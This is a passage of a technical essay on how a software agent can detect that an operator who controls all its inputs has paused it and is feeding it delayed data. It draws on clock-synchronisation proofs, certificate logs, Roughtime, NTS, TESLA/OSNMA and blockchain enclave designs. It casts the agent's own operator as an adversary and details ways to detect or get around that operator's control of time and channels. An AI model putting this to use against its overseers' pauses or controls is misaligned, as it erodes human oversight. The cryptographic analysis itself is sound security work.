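Fuchsia's designers considered making updates wait until the device had the correct time. They decided that this would add little security, because an attacker with a stolen certificate and control of the device's name lookups could also falsify its time. Updates would also fail whenever time synchronisation failed. The designers relied instead on startup checks that prevent the device from running unauthorised software or an old signed build. These checks don't need an upper bound on the current time, but they don't reveal a newer build that an attacker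 is withholding.

### Merge delays in certificate logs

Certificate logs have their own time limit, the maximum merge delay. When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it within that limit, which in older logs was typically one day (86,400 seconds). Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded their limit. Browsers can stop trusting a log that does this.

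The newer Static CT API, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, largely removes the delay. A log must assign the certificate a position before returning the promise, which includes that position. Let's Encrypt says the API eliminates the merge delay. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set a limit of one minute for Google's Chrome browser, and Luke Valenta asked in reply whether the design did not imply a limit of zero. Version 1.1.0 of the specification, announced in March in *static-ct-api v1.1.0* (Ayer, 2026), changed which submissions a log may refuse but not how quickly it must include the others.

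A shorter merge delay makes each tree head more complete when the log signs it, but it doesn't limit how long an operator can keep the head before showing it to the agent. Suppose the agent has a log's promise to add a certificate, dated 11:59 on 1 March, and receives a head dated 12:01 that lacks the certificate. Under a one-minute limit, the head shows that the log broke its promise, but the agent still doesn't know whether today is 1 March or 4 March.

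### Why a stale head passes a consistency proof

A dishonest operator might show different histories of a log to different readers. Consistency proofs expose such a fork. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), an IETF draft standard, defines a consistency proof as a sequence of hashes showing that one state of a log is contained in another.

Take a log whose first six entries are a to f. Ignoring some details of the hashing, its roots at two, four and six entries are

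R₂ = H(a, b)
R₄ = H(R₂, H(c, d))
R₆ = H(R₄, H(e, f)).

An agent that knows R₂ and is offered R₄ needs only one more value, H(c, d), to check that the second tree extends the first. If someone had secretly replaced b in the log, the new root would not match, and finding a value to make it match would require breaking the hash function. The proofs stay short as the log grows, with at most about 31 hashes, or one kilobyte, for a billion entries.

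Suppose the log has four entries at noon on 1 March and six at noon on 4 March. On 4 March, the operator shows the agent R₄ together with H(c, d). The proof succeeds, as it would have on 1 March, because R₄ is a true earlier state of the same log. If the agent later obtained R₆, it would find the two heads consistent. It would learn that it had been behind but have no evidence that the log had been run improperly.

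Sigsum's developers call this a *slow-down attack*. Their meeting notes from August 2021 describe an attacker who controls everyone that a monitor, a program that searches a log for suspicious entries, talks to. The log publishes states a to f, but the attacker shows the monitor only a, b and c, either repeating one state or occasionally moving on to the next. A malicious entry in a later state can then deceive other users while the monitor finds nothing suspicious. According to the notes, neither the log nor its witnesses have misbehaved, so there is nothing to prove afterwards.

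### Dated countersignatures

Sigsum's witnesses sign each new tree head only after checking it against the last one they saw. If enough of them are honest, the log cannot maintain two histories. In September 2021, the developers proposed a warning that the basic format "helps with append-only, not freshness". Sigsum recorded the proposed warning after a discussion of the format.

They disagreed about whether witnesses should also check dates. One participant, mhutchinson, preferred to leave this to monitors, which would have information about each log's usual schedule. Some logs might publish a new head every six hours, while a year-old head might be legitimate for a log that rarely grows. Another, rgdd, replied that a date nobody else had checked was only the log's claim. Sigsum adopted the five-minute limit described earlier. Sigsum's *Timestamp reflections* (2022) states that this limit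 assumes logs and witnesses already have roughly correct clocks. A witness that receives an old head faces the agent's problem on a smaller scale. Notes from June 2021 show that Sigsum considered wording the error as "timestamp is unfresh or someone's clock is wrong".

Outsiders also cannot check whether a witness followed the rule. The August notes give an example in which Alice signs a document with that day's date and Bob forgets to sign until two weeks later. If Bob then writes the original date, nobody can tell from the document that he signed late.

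The current specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, defines a dated countersignature as a statement that, as of the given time, this was the largest consistent tree the witness had observed for that log. An operator therefore cannot get an honest, up-to-date witness to put a new date on an old head. But the operator can save the countersignature with the head, as with any other public record. The newer type of countersignature, which the specification recommends for new systems, may also have a date of zero, which means the witness makes no statement about whether the tree was the latest. A monitor can avoid relying on dates by submitting its own entry and waiting for it to appear, which is a form of challenge ("What an answer to a fresh question proves").

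The specification also allows readers to reject countersignatures dated in the future. This would be a mistake for an agent that has just come out of a concealed pause. Its clock shows noon on 1 March, so a genuine countersignature from noon on 4 March appears to be 72 hours early. If the operator fails to block one and the agent rejects it, the agent discards the evidence that would have revealed the pause. Provided the agent trusts the signer's clock, it should instead raise its lower bound to the later date, as a Fuchsia device could do with a certificate that appears not to be valid yet.

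## A live feed delivered with a constant delay

An operator can delay a beacon's whole stream of outputs as easily as a single record. An agent that follows the beacon continuously instead of checking single records may therefore receive a steady stream of outputs that seem current but are late.

When the agent restarts at noon on 4 March, the operator has a queue of the 4,320 outputs that NIST's beacon published during the pause. The operator delivers the one for 12:01 on 1 March, and a minute later the one for 12:02. The beacon publishes a new output every minute, and the operator adds each one to the end of the queue, so the queue always holds 72 hours of outputs. A year later, the agent is still receiving an output every minute, and each is three days old.

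The stream passes every check the agent can make on it. The outputs are genuine, in order, and arrive the expected minute apart. With Bitcoin, the operator can reproduce the irregular gaps between blocks by recording when each block appeared and delivering them at the same intervals. The dates also match the agent's own clock if it stopped during the pause, because it reads 12:01 on 1 March when the 12:01 output arrives.

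### One equation with two unknowns

*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) proves that this problem affects every method of setting a clock from a one-way signal. In the paper's model, station A has the correct time and broadcasts it, and station B uses the broadcast to correct its own clock. An attacker between them can record the signal and retransmit it later.

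Suppose A sends a signal at time t, and it normally takes p to reach B. The attacker adds a delay D, and B's clock is slow by x. When the signal arrives, B's clock reads

z = t + p + D − x.

B knows t from the signal, p from the distance and z from its own clock. It does not know D, so it assumes there was no added delay and estimates its clock error as

x̂ = t + p − z.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

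x̂ = x − D.

The estimated offset is the true offset minus the added delay. (Narula and Humphreys also include measurement noise and errors in the expected travel time, which are tiny compared with 72 hours.) B has one equation and two unknowns, so many combinations of x and D give the same estimate. For the paused agent, the possibilities are:

| Situation | Clock slow by (x) | Feed delayed by (D) | Estimate (x − D) |
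|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open pause | 72 hours | 0 | 72 hours |
| Concealed pause | 72 hours | 72 hours | 0 |
| Delayed feed, clock kept running | 0 | 72 hours | −72 hours |

The agent estimates zero both when there was no pause and when there was a concealed one. In the last case it sees a discrepancy, but it has to decide which source to believe. If it trusts the feed, it will set a correct clock back by three days.

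The equation still gives a lower bound. The operator cannot deliver an output before the beacon publishes it, so D is never negative and x is at least x̂. The agent's clock is therefore at least as slow as the feed indicates, which is the lateness claim expressed as a clock error.

Signatures do not help either. Narula and Humphreys also considered monitoring for unusual signal strength, looking for the genuine signal alongside the delayed copy, and comparing data with other receivers. They concluded that each makes an attack harder, but a capable attacker can defeat all of them, for instance by delaying the signal to every receiver at once. The agent is worse off than a radio receiver because its operator controls the only channel, so no genuine signal arrives alongside the delayed one.

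### The shifting argument

Jennifer Lundelius and Nancy Lynch used the idea behind this proof in 1984 to show how closely a group of computers can synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages. Yıldırım and Kantarcı call the method "shifting" and apply it to two processors in *Clock Synchronization in Distributed Systems* (2010).

Suppose computers P and Q exchange messages that can take anywhere from one to five seconds.

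1. In one possible run, every message from P to Q takes one second and every message from Q to P takes five.
2. Now imagine a second run in which everything at Q, including the ticking of its clock, happens four seconds later. Messages to Q then take five seconds and messages from Q take one, which is still within the allowed range.
3. In both runs, each computer sends and receives the same messages at the same readings of its own clock. Any synchronisation program will therefore make the same corrections.
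4. The true difference between the clocks has changed by four seconds, so the program must be wrong by at least two seconds in one of the runs.

Lundelius and Lynch showed that when n computers synchronize their clocks, the unavoidable error is (1 − 1/n) times the uncertainty in the message delay. For two computers, this is half the uncertainty.

The concealed pause shifts everything that happens to the agent after noon on 1 March 72 hours later. Each beacon output takes 72 hours longer to arrive, but the agent still sees the same outputs at the same readings on its clock. If the agent also sent messages out, the shift would shorten their travel time by 72 hours, so a message that normally takes a tenth of a second would have to arrive almost three days before the agent sent it. A one-way feed has no outgoing messages, so nothing limits the size of the shift.

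### What a two-way exchange needs

Sending a message back is therefore necessary, but Narula and Humphreys showed that it is not sufficient. In their two-way model, A sends a signal, B replies after a short agreed wait, and A compares the round-trip time with the time it expected. Let L be the largest clock error that the users will tolerate without an alarm. They proved that a secure exchange must meet three conditions:

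1. *Both stations send signals that nobody can predict.* If an attacker can predict A's signal, the attacker can play it to B 50 milliseconds early and then hold B's reply for 50 milliseconds. The round trip looks normal, but B's clock is now wrong by 50 milliseconds. If the attacker can predict B's reply, the attacker can answer A on time and deliver A's signal to B as late as they like.
2. *No route is faster than the one the stations use by more than L, in either direction.* Otherwise an attacker can carry one signal over the faster route and delay the other to compensate. The round trip again looks normal.
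3. *A knows what the round-trip time should be and can measure it, both to within L.* This includes B's wait before replying. If ordinary variation is larger than L, A cannot tell a harmful delay from a slow network.

They also proved that stricter versions of these conditions are sufficient. The errors and avoidable delays must be negligible compared with L. An attacker who delays A's signal by L or more must then hide the delay by making B's reply arrive early, either by forging it or by sending it faster than light.

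The Precision Time Protocol, a widely used two-way standard, does not meet the conditions. It assumes that messages take the same time in both directions, so an attacker who delays only one direction can shift the clock.

Measuring delays accurately enough is practical. Narula and Humphreys simulated a network of ten routers with an average round trip of about 80 microseconds. They set the alarm to detect an added delay of 10 microseconds 99.9% of the time. When A averaged 80 round trips for each decision, it raised a false alarm 1.59% of the time. When it averaged more than 160 round trips, they saw no false alarms in a million trials.

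A delay of 72 hours is about 26 billion times longer, so A would easily notice it. But A is the outside party, and its warning has to reach the agent through the operator. Narula and Humphreys point out that A can instead send its measurements to B and let B do the calculation, which doesn't affect their proof. Here, those measurements would also pass through the operator. The section "What an answer to a fresh question proves" covers what the agent can conclude from its own side of an exchange.

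### Satellite time that needs a clock to check it

Satellite navigation is the most familiar one-way time signal. Galileo, the European Union's system, added Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets receivers authenticate its public signal. The initial service was declared in 2025. OSNMA uses TESLA, the protocol described earlier, so a receiver has to know that the data arrived before its key became public.

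The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore require a receiver to know Galileo's time, normally to within 30 seconds, before it processes any OSNMA data. A receiver that knows the time only to within 330 seconds may still use "slow" tags, whose keys come out five minutes later than usual. If its time is less certain than that, it must not use OSNMA at all.

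An annex states the same limits as a clock uncertainty of less than 15 or 165 seconds in either direction. These figures are half as large because the receiver's clock could be either fast or slow. A receiver whose clock might be 15 seconds fast has to accept data that seems to arrive 15 seconds late. If the clock is actually 15 seconds slow, that data is really 30 seconds late.

The guidelines suggest getting this initial knowledge from a battery-powered internal clock, an external clock or a secure network connection. An internal clock that drifts by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day, would exceed the 15-second allowance in under nine days and the 165-second allowance in about 95 days.

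The receiver cannot safely correct that clock from the satellites. OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position and the time. The guidelines warn that the resulting time is not authenticated and that resetting the clock from it is risky.

Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024), in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, call this a "catch-22". A receiver that gets a rebroadcast signal calculates a time behind the true time, and an attacker could increase the delay gradually until the receiver accepted forged data. They conclude that receivers need a clock that is independent of the satellites and repeatedly checked against an outside source through two-way communication. A self-driving car could make these checks over the internet, while an aircraft might rely on a more stable clock between maintenance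 visits. A clock that is too slow breaks the security without any warning, whereas one that is too fast causes false alarms.

The Galileo guidelines also demonstrate replay. They include test data files for developers, most of them an hour long. One covers the withdrawal of a set of keys and starts at 21:45:01 on 6 October 2023. To use these files, the developer has to set the receiver's time to the date in the file name. A receiver with its clock set back can verify data from 2023 today, which is what an agent does after a concealed pause.

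The guidelines mention that OSNMA's unpredictable bits can make replay harder. This helps against an attacker who retransmits a signal almost immediately and has to guess bits that have not yet arrived. An operator who delays the signal by 72 hours already has all the bits and doesn't need to guess.

An independent clock can also be wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* that attackers could falsify a receiver's local reference time while still satisfying the synchronisation requirement.

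### Demanding enough blocks in time

An agent that follows a blockchain can check how fast blocks arrive. *POSE* (Frassetto, Jauernig and colleagues, 2022) uses this check in a system for running blockchain programs inside enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The owner can still stop an enclave and controls everything it receives, including its copy of the blockchain.

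POSE guards against out-of-date blockchain data in three ways:

- *At registration*, the enclave signs a recent block. A program on the blockchain accepts the enclave only if that block is part of the real chain and is no more than a set number of blocks old.
- *Each time it runs*, the enclave checks that the newest block's timestamp is not too far behind its own clock, which measures elapsed time.
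- *At regular intervals*, the operator must supply at least a certain number of new blocks within a set time, even if the enclave has nothing else to do.

The third check guards against a false chain. An operator could cut an enclave off from the real blockchain and mine a private one, choosing timestamps that match the enclave's clock so that the chain passes the second check. But an operator with a minority of the computing power mines more slowly than the rest of the network combined, and will not produce enough blocks in time to pass the third.

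The time limit has to be loose enough for honest miners to meet it when they are unlucky. To set it for POSE, Frassetto and colleagues used figures from Ethereum, which then relied on mining and averaged about 13 seconds a block. Since 2018, no run of 300 blocks had averaged more than 25 seconds a block, and no run of 50 more than 33. If the enclave requires 300 blocks within 7,500 seconds, the system can tolerate an attacker with up to about a third of the total computing power. Such an attacker has half as much power as the honest miners and needs about 26 seconds a block, just over the 25 seconds allowed. Requiring 50 blocks within 1,650 seconds gives the enclave an answer sooner, but the system then tolerates an attacker with only up to about a quarter of the power.

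A genuine chain delivered late passes this test. Ethereum would have produced about 20,000 blocks in 72 hours at that rate. An operator who delivers them at their original intervals supplies as many blocks per hour as an honest one, because honest miners made them at that speed. The test measures the computing power behind the chain, which the delay does not reduce.

The second check can detect the delay, but only if the enclave's clock kept running during the pause. On 4 March, such a clock would show that the newest block was 72 hours old. The third check also depends on the clock, because if it stops whenever the operator stops the enclave, the operator can take as long as necessary to mine a false chain. An operator with 1% of the honest miners' power would need about four and a half days to mine 300 blocks, but the enclave's clock might not count most of that time.

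| Feed | Clock kept running | Clock stopped with the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| False chain, mined slowly | Block-rate check detects it | Neither check detects it |
| Genuine chain, 72 hours late | Timestamp check detects it | Neither check detects it |

POSE belongs in the middle column because it assumes that the hardware provides a reliable relative clock. The section "Clocks that keep running while the agent is stopped" covers whether an operator can stop such a clock.

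The registration check does not depend on the enclave's clock, because the enclave sends evidence to an outside program that can read the current chain. The check would reject an enclave that was already 72 hours behind, but an operator can pass it honestly and begin the delay afterwards. Frassetto and colleagues note that getting the absolute time from trusted servers would let them set a tighter limit on how far behind an enclave can be.

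### Catching up without being noticed

The operator may eventually want to bring the agent back to the present. Delivering the output for noon on 4 March straight after the one for noon on 1 March would reveal the pause. The operator can instead run the feed slightly fast until the delay is gone.

Changing the delay is riskier for the operator than keeping it constant. Freris, Graham and Kumar (2011) showed in *Fundamental Limits on Synchronizing Clocks Over Networks* that computers exchanging messages can work out the relative speeds of their clocks, but not all of their clock offsets and message delays. A constant delay changes only the apparent offset, but a shrinking delay makes the beacon's clock seem to run faster than the agent's.

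Suppose the operator runs the feed 1% fast. In each hour, the agent receives outputs covering 1.01 hours, so the delay shrinks by 0.01 hours. Closing a gap of 72 hours takes

72 / 0.01 = 7,200 hours,

or 300 days. But after only 200 hours, the agent has received 202 hours of outputs. If its clock has run accurately since the restart, the feed is already two hours ahead of it.

A faster feed closes the gap sooner but is easier to notice:

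| Feed speed | Time to close the gap | Time until the feed is 10 minutes ahead of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% fast | 8.2 years | 6.9 days |
| 1% fast | 300 days | 16.7 hours |
| 10% fast | 30 days | 1.7 hours |
| Double speed | 3 days | 10 minutes |

The agent's clock missed 72 hours, so when the feed reaches the present, it will be 72 hours ahead of that clock, whatever speed the operator chooses. To hide this, the operator would have to keep the difference in speed small enough for the agent to attribute to error in its own clock. If the agent expects errors of up to 20 parts per million, closing the gap at that rate would take about 410 years.

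The agent needs a well-timed feed to notice a small change in speed. NIST's outputs should arrive every 60 seconds, so if the feed runs 1% fast, they arrive every 59.4 seconds. Counting Bitcoin blocks would not reveal this, because the average time between blocks fell by about 16% during November 2026 without any interference. Comparing Bitcoin's timestamps with the local clock would eventually work, but those timestamps can be wrong by hours, so a two-hour lead after 200 hours might not be conclusive.

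An agent with no clock could not make either comparison. The operator could deliver all 72 hours of outputs in a few minutes, and the agent would know only that it had received 4,320 outputs in the right order.

The same arithmetic applies to an operator who tries to create a delay without stopping the agent. A feed running 1% slow would be two hours behind an accurate clock after 200 hours, and would take 7,200 hours to fall 72 hours behind. A pause avoids this discrepancy if it also stops the agent's clock. The operator can easily increase the delay with more pauses like this, but has no way to reduce it that is as hard to detect.

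## What an answer to a fresh question proves

An operator can delay a one-way feed by any amount because the agent sends nothing out. In a *challenge*, the agent sends a nonce to an outside time server, which signs, dates and returns it. The operator cannot prepare for this by saving records, because at noon on 1 March nobody has a signature on a nonce that the agent will generate at 12:03.

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) explains the principle in everyday language. If you send Joe a number that you have never used before, and he returns something that depends on it, then his message originated recently, "in fact, after yours". His reply proves only that it came after your message, so you can be sure it is recent only if you sent the number recently.

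"A Logic of Authentication" divides time into the past, which is everything before the current exchange began, and the present, which is everything since. A nonce shows that a reply belongs to the present, but the paper's logic sets no limit on how long the present lasts. A reply that arrives 72 hours after the question still counts as present.

### An upper bound on an earlier moment

Suppose the agent has read an answer dated T₀ and later sends a new nonce, which comes back with the date T₁. If the server's clock is right, four events happened in this order:

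1. The server signed the first answer, at T₀.
2. The agent read that answer, at time r.
3. The agent sent the new nonce, at time s.
4. The server signed the nonce, at T₁.

The agent could not read the answer before the server signed it, and the server could not sign the nonce before the agent sent it. So

T₀ ≤ r ≤ s ≤ T₁,

and therefore

s − r ≤ T₁ − T₀.

At most T₁ − T₀ passed between the reading and the sending. If T₀ is 11:58 and T₁ is 12:03 on 1 March, the bound is five minutes, and the agent can work this out without its own clock. If the operator had stopped the agent for 72 hours between the two events, the second answer would be dated 11:58 on 4 March or later. If each date may be wrong by up to three seconds in either direction, the bound becomes five minutes and six seconds.

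The first date only gives a lower bound on r, so a beacon output from 11:58 would work as well as a challenge. The second date gives the agent a latest possible time for one of its own actions, which no public record can provide. The photographer who published a hash in the classified advertisements used the same method, and so did Abadi and colleagues when they required signers to write to the ledger.

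### The return leg

The bound stops at the moment the agent sends its nonce. It does not cover the *return leg*, the time between the server signing an answer and the agent reading it. The operator could forward the nonce promptly, collect the answer dated 12:03, and then stop the agent and its clock for 72 hours before delivering it.

| Event | Honest operator | Operator who holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
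| Agent reads the answer dated 11:58 | 11:58, 1 March | 11:58, 1 March |
| Agent sends a nonce and the server signs it | 12:03, 1 March | 12:03, 1 March |
| Agent reads the answer dated 12:03 | 12:03, 1 March | 12:03, 4 March |
| Agent sends another nonce and the server signs it | 12:08, 1 March | 12:08, 4 March |

When the agent reads the 12:03 answer, it has the same evidence in both columns. Its bound is also correct in both, because only five minutes passed between when it took its first reading and when it sent the nonce. But it would be a mistake for the agent to conclude that it is still 12:03 on 1 March.

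The agent can detect the delay only through its next challenge. The server dates its reply 12:08 on 4 March, which is 72 hours and five minutes after the previous one. The agent cannot tell from the dates when the delay occurred. The operator may have held the earlier answer, stopped the agent after it read that answer, or held the new nonce before it reached the server. Holding a nonce before it reaches the server doesn't hide the delay, because the server's date already includes it.

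Sending a challenge every five minutes limits how long an agent can run after a pause without finding out, provided that the operator keeps forwarding its nonces. It doesn't limit the pause itself, which could last a year. The operator can delay discovery by one interval by holding an answer. If no nonce is outstanding when the operator stops the agent, the operator has no answer to the first challenge after the restart that would conceal the pause. An agent that sends a new nonce as soon as it reads each answer reduces the interval to a single exchange, but it can never check whether the latest answer was delayed on its way back.

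All this assumes that the agent never generates the same nonce twice ("When the agent can be rewound or its checks are run for it").

### How an old key could pass for a new one

Cryptographers met the problem of undated messages in a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. It lets two people, Alice and Bob, obtain a shared secret key, called a session key, from a server that they both trust:

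1. Alice sends the server her name, Bob's name and a nonce.
2. The server replies with the nonce, a new session key and a sealed note for Bob, all encrypted so that only Alice can read them. The note contains the session key and Alice's name, encrypted so that only Bob can read it.
3. Alice forwards the note to Bob.
4. Bob sends Alice a nonce of his own, encrypted with the session key.
5. Alice subtracts one from Bob's nonce and returns it, encrypted with the same key.

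Alice knows that the server's reply is new because it contains her nonce, but Bob has no way to date the note. Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, considered what happens if someone steals a session key. A thief who has copied the note can send it to Bob again months later and use the stolen key to answer his nonce. The exchange in steps 4 and 5 shows Bob that somebody with the key is answering now, but not that the key is current.

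*Authentication Revisited* summarised the criticism as meaning that an enemy could impersonate Alice indefinitely. When Burrows and colleagues analysed the protocol with their logic, the proof worked only if Bob assumed the note was fresh. Needham and Schroeder had not realised they were making this assumption.

Denning and Sacco fixed this by putting a timestamp in the note, which also made steps 4 and 5 unnecessary. Bob compares the timestamp with his clock and refuses an old note. According to *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993), most authentication services in practical use at the time relied on timestamps, including Kerberos, a widely used login system. However, a timestamp does not stop a quick replay. LSV, a French computer science laboratory, lists an attack published by Gavin Lowe in 1997 in which an intruder sends the same note twice and Bob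 accepts it as the start of a second conversation. If Bob's clock had stopped for 72 hours, he would also accept notes that were three days old.

The other repair lets Bob ask a question by supplying a nonce that the server has to include in the note. An old note will contain the wrong nonce. Burrows and colleagues traced the weakness to Bob never starting an exchange with the server himself. *A Key Distribution Protocol Using Event Markers* (Bauer, Berson and Feiertag, 1983) proposed a protocol that did not require anyone to keep track of absolute time, and Needham and Schroeder published their own version, which begins with Bob, in 1987.

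Like Bob, the agent can use a clock or a question. If it uses only a question, the reply can still be delayed on its way back. If someone holds Bob's note for 72 hours and uses the time to steal the session key, the nonce in the note will still match. Bob can reject late replies only if he can measure how long he has waited.

### Network Time Security

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which for decades had no authentication in ordinary use. IETF's *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, published in 2020, added authentication. The client and server first agree on secret keys over an encrypted connection. Each request then carries a unique identifier, which the server includes in its authenticated reply. In October 2026, Obleukhov announced in *NTS* that Meta's public time service supports the standard. He explains that a replayed response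 contains the wrong identifier, so it does not match any request the client is waiting on.

An NTP client sets its clock as if the request and the reply took equally long. If the whole exchange took time D, the reply took between zero and D, so the client's estimate of D/2 is wrong by at most D/2. According to the IETF standard, an attacker who delays one direction can cause an error of up to this size, and "cryptographic means do not provide a feasible way" to prevent it. Clients can limit the error by rejecting slow exchanges. The limit is usually one second, including the delay between the server and its own reference clock, so a delay attack can cause an error of at most half a second.

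The client uses its own clock to measure D, the time between sending the question and receiving the answer. If the operator holds the answer for 72 hours and the clock keeps running, D is 72 hours and the client rejects the answer. If the clock stops with the agent, D may seem to be a tenth of a second. The agent then calculates that its error is at most a twentieth of a second, when it is actually three days.

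Network Time Security has another weakness for an agent that distrusts its operator, because the client holds the same secret keys that authenticate the server's replies. An operator who can read the agent's memory can copy those keys and forge replies with any date and the correct identifier. An enclave would protect the keys, or the agent could use a server that signs its answers with a key only the server has.

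### Roughtime

Roughtime works this way. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies the current version, which is designed for clients "without any idea of what time it is". The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved it as an experimental specification in March 2026, and by late April it was in final editing.

A client sends a 32-byte nonce. The server hashes many clients' requests into one Merkle tree and signs the root, so one signature covers all of them. The answer also gives a time M and a radius R in seconds, and the server guarantees that it signed between M − R and M + R. Ladd and Dansarie point out that a valid answer proves only that the server vouches for the date, not that the date is correct.

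The client therefore asks at least three servers, run by different parties, one after another, and then goes through the same list again. For every nonce after the first, it hashes the previous answer together with a new random number. Anyone who later sees the answers and the random numbers can confirm the order in which the client received them. For each answer *i* that came before an answer *j*, the client checks that

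Mᵢ − Rᵢ ≤ Mⱼ + Rⱼ.

If the check fails, at least one server gave a wrong date, and the client has proof that it can publish.

The second round is necessary because a server whose clock is behind can pass the first. Suppose the client begins with a server that is three hours behind. It answers 9:00 and the others then answer 12:00, so the times appear to be in order. In the second round, the first server answers 9:00 again, after the others have answered 12:00, and the check fails.

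This check exposes bad servers, but not an operator who delays messages. With three servers and two rounds, the client receives six answers. If the operator pauses the agent after the third, the dates jump from 1 March to 4 March but are still in order, so the agent would have to notice the jump itself. If the operator delays the sixth answer instead, there is no jump. Under Roughtime, clients should also reject an answer that takes too long, but each implementation sets its own limit, and the client again measures the delay with its own clock.

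After a successful measurement, the client can keep an estimate of the time by widening its margin of error as its clock drifts. If the clock's rate is wrong by at most a fraction φ, the margin grows by φd over d seconds. But the client measures d with the same clock, so if the clock stopped for 72 hours, those hours would add nothing to the margin.

To set up its keys, a Network Time Security client has to check the server's certificate, which requires knowing the date. Ladd and Dansarie suggest getting a first estimate of the date from Roughtime. Vehicle makers can use either protocol with Uptane, whose guide also lets each small computer in a car include a token for the time source in its regular report. A computer with no connection of its own can therefore send a question through the Primary, but it depends on the Primary to deliver both the question and the answer, as the agent depends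 on its operator.

### Asking a whole ledger

The agent can also send its challenge to a blockchain by having the operator publish a nonce there. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Ekiden*, worked out how to check the result. Their system runs programs in enclaves and stores the programs' data on a blockchain. The host, who owns the machine, can delay the enclave's clock readings. The enclave needs to know that the host has really published a message *m*, and has not mined a false chain to make it look published. Their *proof of publication* works as follows:

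1. The enclave stores a recent block, which tells it how hard mining currently is.
2. It asks a timer for the time and receives t₁.
3. It then generates a nonce and tells the host to publish *m* and the nonce together.
4. The host returns a series of blocks that contains them, with *n* blocks as confirmation.
5. The enclave asks the timer for the time again, receives t₂, and accepts the proof only if

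t₂ − t₁ < n × τ × ε.

Here τ is the average time between blocks and ε is a slack factor, which allows for periods when honest miners are unlucky.

With 80 confirmations, ten minutes between blocks and a slack of 1.6, the limit is 1,280 minutes, or 21 hours and 20 minutes. In that time, the Bitcoin network finds 128 blocks on average, but the host needs only 80. Cheng and colleagues calculated that an honest proof fails with a probability of 2⁻¹⁹, or about once in 524,000 attempts.

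An attacker with 25% of the network's power would find only about 32 blocks in the same time, and would need an expected 2¹¹² hashes to forge a proof. A Bitcoin block then took about 2⁷³ hashes, so the forgery would take as much work as 2³⁹ blocks, or about ten million years of mining by the entire network. At the November 2026 rate of about 2⁷⁹ hashes a block, the forgery would take 64 times as many hashes.

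The host gains nothing by delaying t₁. The enclave generates the nonce only after t₁ arrives, so a delay uses up part of the measured interval before the host can start mining.

Unlike POSE's block-rate check, this test rejects a genuine chain that the operator saved earlier, because the saved blocks do not contain the agent's nonce. If the agent restarts on 4 March and then generates a nonce, the operator has to publish it in a new block, and that block's header gives the true date to within the usual error.

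An operator who can stop the timer can still hide a pause on the return leg. For example, the operator publishes the nonce on 1 March and lets the agent run for the 13 hours and 20 minutes that 80 blocks take on average. The operator then stops the agent and its timer for 72 hours before delivering the blocks. The timer shows 13 hours and 20 minutes, and the proof passes. A timer that kept running would show 85 hours and 20 minutes, far above the limit. Even with such a timer, the test is coarse, because it lets the host deliver an average series of blocks up to eight hours late.

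### Letting the ledger reject outdated work

Cheng and colleagues also found a way for an enclave to work safely without knowing whether its view of the blockchain is current. They wrote that, without a synchronised clock, "there is no definitive countermeasure" against someone who delays messages from the blockchain. They therefore moved the check from the enclave to the blockchain, which always has the latest data.

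When an enclave runs a program, it computes a new state from the stored one and submits the new state with a hash of the old one. The blockchain accepts the update only if that hash matches its current state. Suppose an account is at version 8 on 1 March and at version 11 on 4 March. An enclave that resumes on 4 March after a concealed pause may calculate a payment from version 8, but the blockchain will refuse it. The operator can't get the payment accepted by hiding the newer versions, even if the enclave doesn't know the date.

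The enclave must also keep the result secret until the blockchain accepts the update. Otherwise, the operator could run the program on an old state and use the result even though the blockchain rejects the update. The enclave therefore encrypts the result before sending it to the user and releases the key only after it has a proof of publication for the new state.

This protects the account but does not show the agent how old its information is. If nobody else changes the account for 72 hours, it will still be at version 8 on 4 March, and the blockchain will accept the payment. That is harmless if the payment depends only on the balance. If the payment was due by noon on 2 March, the blockchain has to check the deadline separately. The method also does not help when the agent's work never goes through a ledger. Someone who asks the agent for advice on 4 March may act on three-day-old information,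 with no blockchain to reject it.

### A time server that helps the operator

The two-answer bound holds only if the server is honest. At 12:03 on 4 March, a server that colludes with the operator can sign the agent's new nonce with the date 12:03 on 1 March. The signature is valid and the nonce matches, so the agent calculates that at most five minutes have passed since it read the 11:58 answer. If the server also subtracts 72 hours from the time in every later answer, the agent's challenges will never reveal the pause.

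A stolen key has the same effect, as in Uptane's freeze attack. Roughtime servers reduce the risk by signing answers with temporary keys, each valid only for a stated period, which lets them keep their long-term keys offline. But Ladd and Dansarie warn that a temporary key remains dangerous after it expires, because a thief can still use it to sign dates within that period. If a temporary key expires on 2 March and someone steals it on 3 March, an operator concealing a pause can use it on 4 March to answer the agent's new nonces with dates from 1 March.

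Roughtime protects the agent by having it ask several servers. Suppose one server colludes and two are honest. The honest answers are dated 4 March. In the second round, the colluding server's answer, dated 1 March, comes after at least one of them, so the order check fails. To prevent this, the operator has to block both honest servers, but then the agent receives only one of the three answers it needs. To deceive the agent completely, the operator needs the help or the keys of every server whose answer the agent requires.

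The agent can detect a colluding server this way, but it may not be able to warn anyone, because it can only send its proof out through the operator. Publishing a linked record of all answers, as Haber and Stornetta's timestamping service did, would not solve the problem either. The server could leave the backdated answer out of the public record, and the agent could discover the omission only if it had an up-to-date copy.

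### When no answer comes

An operator who cannot produce a convincing answer can refuse to forward the challenge. The agent then receives nothing, which also happens when a network fails or a server is down.

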